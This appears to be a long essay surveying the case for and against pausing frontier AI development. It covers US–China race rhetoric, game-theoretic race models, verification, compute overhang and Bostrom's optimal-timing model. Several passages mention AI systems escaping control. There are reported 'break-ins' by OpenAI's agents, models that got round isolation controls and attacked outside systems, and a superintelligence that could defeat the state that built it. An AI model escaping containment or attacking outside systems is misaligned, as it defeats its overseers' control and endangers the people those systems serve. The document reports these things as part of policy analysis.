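In American debates the hostile rival is usually China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes this line as the essence of the view. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. When the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the American Enterprise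 Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

Amodei's version carries particular weight because he runs a leading company and wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against a pause because of the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

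In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that a pause was infeasible because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democratic countries stopped. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, since the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

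In the same essay Amodei described even a substantial slowdown as "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking for a slower pace, persuaded by AI's growing part in its own development and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. His view of what was worth attempting had changed within nine months, mostly because he saw greater danger and not because China had become easier to deal with.

### Companies and states

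Companies compete for revenue, staff and investors. According to Fudan University's description of a June 2026 report, Anthropic researchers thought that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. They therefore proposed that laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification. Investors also discourage restraint. Amodei said in an interview that "many trillions of dollars of capital" line up against him when he proposes even slight restraint.

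*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on an AI company into three parts. First, the company discounts the future, valuing profits now above profits later. Second, a disaster would also hurt people outside the company, whose losses do not appear in its accounts. Third, the company is in a contest where arriving first is worth more than arriving second.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

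States compete for military and economic power, and a government that falls behind may fear for its country's independence, while a company may lose its customers. A government can also impose the same limit on every company in its territory, so that none of them loses ground to the others by obeying. As Amodei points out, some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. No higher authority can impose a limit on both the United States and China.

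Competition between companies is a good reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail, but a poor argument against a halt imposed by law. An argument that competition rules out any halt therefore has to be about competition between states.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that many later papers build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

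A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

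1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*.
4. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Each additional team lowers the level of safety precautions, because a team with a smaller chance of winning has less to lose by being careless. Enmity between teams also lowers it.

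Their other two cases give teams more information. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Information raises the risk because a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. It takes full precautions only when its lead is at least *e*. Adding teams does not always raise the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

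The model does not show that a halt would fail. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements and cannot decline to build the AI, so somebody always builds it. The model does show how rivalry can make building the AI more dangerous, which is as much a reason to want a halt as to doubt that one would work.

### A worked example

Halting becomes a possible choice in a simpler game with two sides. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

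If both sides halt, each gets 30. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets −50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 25 on average. If a catastrophe occurs, each side gets −1,000 instead. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one side races and *p* if both do.

A side that races alone therefore gets 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, or 100 − 1,100*q*. The other results follow in the same way:

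| One side's expected result | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 30 | −50 − 950*q* |
| Race | 100 − 1,100*q* | 25 − 1,025*p* |

If the rival halts, racing is better when 100 − 1,100*q* is more than 30, which means that *q* is below 70/1,100, or about 6.4%. If the rival races and a second racer adds no danger, *p* equals *q* and racing is better by 75 − 75*q*. This is positive unless catastrophe is certain, because the side that halts would run the same risk without any chance of winning.

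Below 6.4%, then, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer halting together to racing together. Above 6.4%, each side does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so mutual halting and mutual racing are both stable.

The answer changes again if a second racer adds danger, for example because both sides cut corners. Against a racing rival, halting is better when −50 − 950*q* > 25 − 1,025*p*, which means *p* > (75 + 950*q*)/1,025. At *q* = 10%, the threshold is 170/1,025, or about 16.6%. Above that, halting is better whatever the rival does.

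| *q* and *p* | Halt, rival halts | Race, rival halts | Halt, rival races | Race, rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 30 | 78 | −69 | 4.5 | Both race |
| 10% and 10% | 30 | −10 | −145 | −77.5 | Both halt, or both race |
| 10% and 20% | 30 | −10 | −145 | −180 | Both halt |

The race argument therefore depends on how dangerous each side believes the technology to be and on how bad a catastrophe would be. The 6.4% threshold assumes a loss of 1,000. It would fall to about 0.7% if the loss were 10,000 and rise to 35% if the loss were 100.

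A halt requires both governments to be worried about the risk. If one believes the risk is 2%, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the risk is 10%, and that a second racer doesn't increase it, will then race too, because its payoff is −77.5 if it races and −145 if it doesn't.

The example also shows where Amodei disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues. Someone who thinks a careful company improves the race by joining it believes that *p* is lower than *q*, and so has a strong reason to stay in. In two of Armstrong and colleagues' three cases, an extra competitor never makes the outcome safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed. These results count against Amodei's view, but neither model includes anything like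 the recruits in his argument, who carry good practices from one company to another.

### Later models

In most of the recent models, too, the outcome depends on the level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to advance their capability, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is below that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at the lower rate β as its rival's capability rises.

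The result is easiest to follow if the danger beyond the safe level is a constant rate, λ. Racing together gives the firms extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) compared with keeping pace with safety research. If λ is below this, both firms prefer to race and have no reason to agree to slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If λ is above this, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an endless race is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two limits, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research.

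With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by waiting. As *g* approaches zero, pacing becomes almost a halt and the limits rise towards 1 and 2. So in this model competing firms can sustain pacing at levels of danger too low to sustain an open-ended halt. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits firms would lose in a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier.

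Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. In the middle range of danger, pacing may fail if firms can hide new capabilities for too long before deploying them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so information only helps them judge how much safety they can cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to each other, so a firm that can see its rival cheating can stop cooperating. AI companies make decisions continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is the better guide to whether they should be open about their progress.

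*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges at much higher levels of risk. When players must commit to either safe or unsafe development throughout, only unsafe development is stable below a maximum risk of about 51.5%, and only safe development is stable above about 92.1%. The thresholds are high because an unsafe player loses only its winnings in a disaster, whereas in the worked example the loss is ten times the prize.

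Roussel and colleagues apply the approach to two states, which either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the cost of losing control, the size of one state's lead, the advantage of winning and the uncertainty about the technology. Four situations can result:

- If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If both fear defeat more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level.
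- In between, either outcome is stable, and the result depends on trust.
- If the leader is afraid but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it, the leader pauses and the other races.

The last case fits the warning about handing the lead to someone less careful, but it is only one of four. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, while their model depends on what governments themselves believe.

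*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma at any level of danger. In its model, each country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other continues always loses. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misaligned AI is a future one. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both sides, so the risk of one can never give a country in the model a reason to stop.

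Several of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes two equal players, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the real race too. Each additional player would also have to keep to a halt, so two-player results probably make an agreement look easier than it would be.

### Why a prisoner's dilemma does not rule out an agreement

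An agreement to halt may work even when each side would race without one. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer halting together to racing together, so both have something to gain from an agreement. They need a way to make cheating leave a side worse off than complying.

In the worked example at 2% risk, a side that cheats successfully gets 78 instead of 30. Suppose the other side has a chance *d* of discovering the cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms, which would leave the cheater with only 4.5. Cheating is then worth 78 − 73.5*d*, which is less than 30 once *d* is above about 65%. Penalties such as sanctions would lower that threshold. If the other side discovers the cheating too late to catch up, its threat to join the race is a much weaker deterrent.

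Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for firms that watch each other continuously. In the arrangement they study, each firm keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. If the danger stays below the model's upper limit, this arrangement is stable exactly when each firm does at least as well when both keep pace as when both race.

Amodei's argument therefore also depends on his claim that there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. That claim is about inspectors, chips and treaties, which people can change, and it doesn't follow from the fact that rivals compete.

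### Whether a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give whichever state built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

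A race to superintelligence could start a war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw an American project about to make its weapons useless would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. If it did not understand what was at stake, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. If it did not know about the project, it would have no reason to attack, but a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. If it held off because it thought it could win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

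They see two more dangers for a country that avoids a war. First, an AI that could defeat the strongest armies could also defeat the state that built it. To gain such a lead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which is when people would find it hardest to control. Second, if people did control it, the few in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, and the United States might lose the democracy it had been racing to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

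Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. This is the second row of the worked example. Verification then only has to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a lone racer gets 2 and its rival nothing, as a trust dilemma requires, then holding back is better once the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same. In the worked example at 10% risk, the threshold is about 63%, so how imperfect verification can be depends heavily on the payoffs.

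They also give an example that seems to favour racing. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision, so the example supports building only if no such agreement is available.

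This reply is convincing against people who hold both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage. States could then survive coming second, so they would have less reason to attack their rivals or to halt, and ordinary competition could continue. The reply is also weaker against Amodei, who thinks careful developers can keep the risk of losing control small.

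The assumption that governments understand the stakes is doubtful too. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that did so would be less likely to start a preventive war, but would also see no reason to agree to a halt. In the worked example, such a government would be a side that puts *q* close to zero.

### Whether race talk creates the race

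In a trust dilemma, each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so talk of a race can help to start one. In the worked example at 10% risk, a government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to keep to a halt should halt too. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuade it that the likelihood is only 50%, it should race, even though neither the danger of the technology nor the rival's plans have changed.

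Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thinks something like this is happening. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States. Elsewhere he warns that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

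Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, gives examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. The story also affects people in China. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

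Academic critics have made similar points. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds critics who think the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves the commercial interests of technology and defence companies, and makes cooperation on research and regulation harder.

Companies may profit from the claim that there is a race, but the claim can still be true. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they are pursuing AGI. Talk of a race can also cause one. If years of such talk have convinced officials in both countries that the other is racing, talking differently will not restore their trust without evidence that each can check. And if both governments think the risk is very low, trust makes no difference, because each would race even if it expected the other to halt.

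Still, the race argument is weaker if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about who is competing. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, much of the present race is between companies that a single government could restrain by law, and the United States would risk less by restraining them than the race argument implies. It would still run some risk, because a Chinese government that is not racing now could start once it saw a chance to take the lead.

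## The view that a pause would do harm

Some people would oppose a pause even if every rival agreed to it, because they expect it to leave the world worse off. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a well-known case for this in *AI pause will likely backfire*, written in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She worried that a pause would hinder safety research, push work elsewhere, and create an overhang, in which hardware keeps improving during the pause and AI capabilities jump when it ends. Other critics fear that a pause would never end, or that people would die waiting for cures that superintelligence could have provided.

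### Safety research without stronger models

Engineers seldom get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process, because alignment researchers would be able to test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which companies could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on. They produced theories and philosophical arguments instead, which in her view did very little to show how to align powerful AI.

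That argument is now partly out of date. In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 becoming much better aligned, so further study of it seemed to offer little. Ralston (2026) points out in *Stop!* that several frontier companies have since reported models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside systems. If a pause began now, researchers would have plenty to investigate, because they would have models that misbehave in serious ways.

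Her general point still holds, since researchers learn more from a system than from its weaker predecessors. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" when developers first have a system capable of AGI, because they could test it in confined conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety work. This is a reason to pause late rather than never. However, overhang makes a late pause the most dangerous kind.

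### Overhang

To illustrate overhang, suppose AI normally gains one unit of capability a year, half from larger training runs and what developers learn from them, and half from better chips and methods. Governments then ban training for two years, but chips and methods keep improving.

1. During the ban models stay the same, but chips and methods advance by one unit.
2. When the ban ends, developers put all of that into their next models, and gain a year's normal progress in the time it takes to train them.
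3. They are then one year behind where they would have been, although the ban lasted two.

More generally, if a share *s* of normal progress continues during a pause of *D* years, the pause delays development by *D*(1 − *s*) years, and the jump afterwards equals *D* × *s* years of normal progress.

| Share of progress that continues | Delay from a two-year stop | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 years | 0.2 years of progress |
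| 50% | 1 year | 1 year of progress |
| 90% | 0.2 years | 1.8 years of progress |

The jump matters more when superintelligence is close. If it was four years away when the ban began, and half of progress continued, it would arrive after five years, and developers would still have three years of ordinary progress in which to prepare. If it was only six months away, the jump would carry them past it. The delay would be longer, at about 18 months, but nobody would have had any experience with the systems in between. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this. When progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones.

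Nobody knows the share. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. Methods may improve faster than hardware. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, the same budget would then buy the equivalent of about 11 times as much compute. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers could not test new methods in large training runs.

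A pause avoids most of the overhang if it covers chips and research as well as training. As Bostrom describes it, the ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research on better algorithms. The MIRI treaty would also restrict research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on all investment in and work on general AI capabilities. Under such a pause, companies would have little reason to stockpile.

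Narrower pauses are more exposed to a surge in training when they end. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on only the biggest training runs. His plan would let companies keep selling the use of their existing models (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). They would therefore have good reason to keep buying chips to serve their customers, and could switch those chips to training as soon as the pause ended.

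Belrose expected governments not to restrict hardware, because the same chips go into consumer electronics and many kinds of scientific work. Governments could also lift a pause gradually. If they let developers use the saved-up year of progress over two years, models would improve at 1.5 times the normal speed instead of all at once. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up. Her doubt is reasonable, but it is about politics. A pause does not have to create an overhang, and the size of any overhang depends on what the pause covers.

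### Displaced research and the police state

Belrose assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. She predicted that under such a pause, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers would join companies in other countries, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and more interest in destructive uses.

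These are good reasons to prefer a pause that covers every major developer, including armies. The leading American companies are also less likely to look for a country with laxer rules than they seemed in 2023. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. But companies can agree publicly without slowing down. The prediction about illegal laboratories depends on how easily a project can stay secret.

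A pause that covered everyone might need heavy policing. At the same event as Hendrycks, Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on determinism, had given the reasoning in 2023. He argued from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computing cost around $1 million at the time, a price a great many groups could afford. He also thought that a global ban that made chips 11 times as expensive to produce might cause a delay of only about a decade, because ordinary hardware progress would bring the cost back down.

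Barnett's figure describes what much better methods might eventually allow, since DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much compute and is not human-level AI. His estimate of a decade also assumes that chips would keep improving at their old speed under a ban that had shrunk the market for them. He thinks a police state might be needed to keep a pause going for more than a few decades, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. That objection is serious for a halt meant to last for generations, but weak against a five-year pause, when inspectors would mostly have to watch very large data centres.

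### A pause that never ends

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of long legal restrictions on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. He meant restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. A ban that delayed it by 11 years and then ended would count, so the estimate covers more than permanent bans. It is one person's judgement, and the range is wide.

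He sees three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could extend a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for what it intended to be three months. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.
- They could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone can comply, as has happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

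The precedents Barnett cites are mixed evidence. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA, and the US pause in funding for gain-of-function research ended too. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to the 1963 treaty, which is still in force.

AI might follow the second pattern because of the test governments would set for ending a pause. Many people fear that an AI could hide its intentions even from close inspection. Barnett doubted that companies could prove a system safe within decades if they were required to. The Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe, which is a little easier to reach than proof but could still take a very long time. Overhang could lengthen the pause further, since each extra year would make the jump at the end larger and governments more reluctant to allow it.

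Bostrom suggests that people might also keep putting off superintelligence. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Even without this inconsistency, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might each of their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or international body controlled the timing.

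The most recent version of this fear is about funding. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong essay of 30 November, argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward, steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum and investors are easily frightened, it argues, a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest, and restarting would be hard. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

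Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, had taken the opposite view on the same forum almost three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she says a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also questions why people today should think they are so much more capable of acting than people in the future.

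Grace has the better case on investment. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, and recovered both times. If chips keep improving, as wolajacy expects, a restart would also be cheaper. If spending fell by 90% and stayed there, hardware improving at Belrose's rate would make up for the loss in a little over eight years. A pause also wouldn't have to cut companies off from their revenue. Hendrycks would let them keep selling existing models. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, would have a company that pauses move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else stopped.

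Grace's argument is less convincing about law and public opinion. Voters and officials can turn against a technology even when they understand its value, as they did with nuclear power in Germany. An AI pause that began in public anger could be harder to end than one that officials adopted as a technical precaution. There is little evidence so far on government-imposed stops to AI. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, but it did not stop training.

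### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of the people who died during a delay could have been saved. In his paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and considers when the operation should take place.

He maximises the expected remaining years of life of the people who are alive now. The basic model has four inputs:

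- People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which means a yearly death rate, *m*₀, of 1/40.
- After a successful launch they have 1,400 years left, so the death rate, *m*₁, falls to 1/1,400. This is roughly the rate among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.
- A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀.
- Safety work reduces that probability by a fraction *g* each year.

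If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching with a risk *x* is better when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When people can also choose to wait, they gain from safer technology but some of them die first. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

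If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of launching today | Safety improves 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

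The best delay is short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, and waiting is often pointless when safety improves very slowly. A long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still useful. Where some delay is worthwhile, the risk remaining at the best launch time depends only on how fast safety improves. If it improves by 10% a year, launching at the best time in this model still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone.

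Bostrom then considers other factors. If people value the future 3% less for each year they have to wait, the delay at 20% risk and 10% progress rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. A better quality of life after superintelligence shortens most delays, while caution about gambling one's life lengthens them. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor generally favours an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

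In a more realistic version of Bostrom's model, safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible. The best plan is then often to pause at that point for months or a few years before full deployment. It can also be best to speed up development before then. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch comes after 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, developers should launch sooner when a system passes them and wait longer when it fails.

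Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves out a great deal. It counts only people alive today and assumes that someone can control the timing, and he says it does not on its own support any policy. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect which date is best all things considered. In 2003 he had worked out the answer for someone who values all future people equally. Barnett recounts that a delay of more than 10 million years could then be worth it to reduce the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Most of the difference between 8 months and 10 million years comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

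The short delays also depend on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay at 20% risk and 10% progress would rise from 8 months to almost 11 years. Adding up years of life also leads to a conclusion few people would accept. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, under the simple model, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity would be worthwhile, provided the survivors each live for 1,400 years.

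Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responds to the worry about lost benefits by arguing that many of them do not require superintelligence. He says that specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives, and that the world has only begun to use existing general models. Hendrycks would exempt such narrow systems from his pause. He adds that most frontier companies have few people working on healthcare, because their revenue comes from coding.

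Bostrom's model supports this reply if specialised AI produces good treatments for ageing. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. But he expects medical gains from systems short of AGI to arrive slowly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. A pause of a few years would therefore do real harm if superintelligence could do what he hopes. A long halt would do much more harm, unless ordinary medicine made waiting safer.

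### Too short or too long

Opponents of a pause often say both that it would not last and that it would never end. The same pause cannot do both, so at most one of these can be the main objection to a given proposal. An opponent can still present them as a dilemma, in which a loosely enforced pause would collapse and a tightly enforced one might never end. Barnett comes close to making this argument.

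A pause is more likely to end early if:

- it covers only one company or country and rivals are close behind;
- chips and methods keep improving, so that more groups could break it;
- the parties cannot check on one another.

A pause is more likely to become permanent if:

- a single international body decides when it ends;
- it covers chips and research as well as training, and leaves no country where the work can continue;
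- the law demands proof of safety;
- it came about through a political movement that treats superintelligence as shameful in itself.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He warns that leads are now a few months at most, so the pause would be brief. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle.

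Measures that reduce the risk of a sudden catch-up after a pause can increase the risk that the pause becomes permanent, and vice versa. Limits on chips and research reduce the overhang and make a pause harder to break, but they also remove the competition that might otherwise end it. A fixed end date guards against permanence, but it also lets companies plan to have their chips ready by then. For a two-year stop on training in the United States alone, the sudden catch-up is the more serious worry. For the MIRI treaty or a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, the more serious worry is that nobody will be able to lift the ban even after the reasons for it have gone.

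## The view that a delay is worth having

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of the delay argument. He thinks that a decision never to develop superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that it could not be sustained anyway because real efforts at restraint are too imperfect. He still wants people to be able to slow development, because safety research takes time. If researchers need two years to make a system safe and developers would build it in one, a one-year delay gives the researchers time to finish, even if somebody was always going to build the system eventually. He can therefore grant the first five premises set out earlier and still reject the sixth, that delay has no value.

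### Carlsmith's account of restraint

Carlsmith treats capability restraint as one of three abilities that people need to develop AI safely. The other two are safety progress (the ability to build each new level of capability without disaster) and risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger). People need less restraint when safety research moves faster.

Many critics of restraint say it will never happen. Carlsmith replies that if they admit humanity could survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is to die. This is a little unfair to critics who think the same effort would save more lives if spent on technical research. Carlsmith accepts that this is the right comparison, and he wants people to work on both restraint and technical research.

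Restraint can be individual or collective. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down and using the extra time to work on safety. It can also drop out of the race, accept that it will fall behind, and perhaps publish safety research for others to use. It can do either without anyone else's agreement. But the extra time can't exceed the developer's lead, and dropping out doesn't make the companies still racing any less dangerous.

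Collective restraint includes domestic law, treaties, and pressure by one state on another. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic law, but he has more hope for it than for restraint between rival states. Regulators already demand detailed safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and he thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to provide a safety case at least as detailed.

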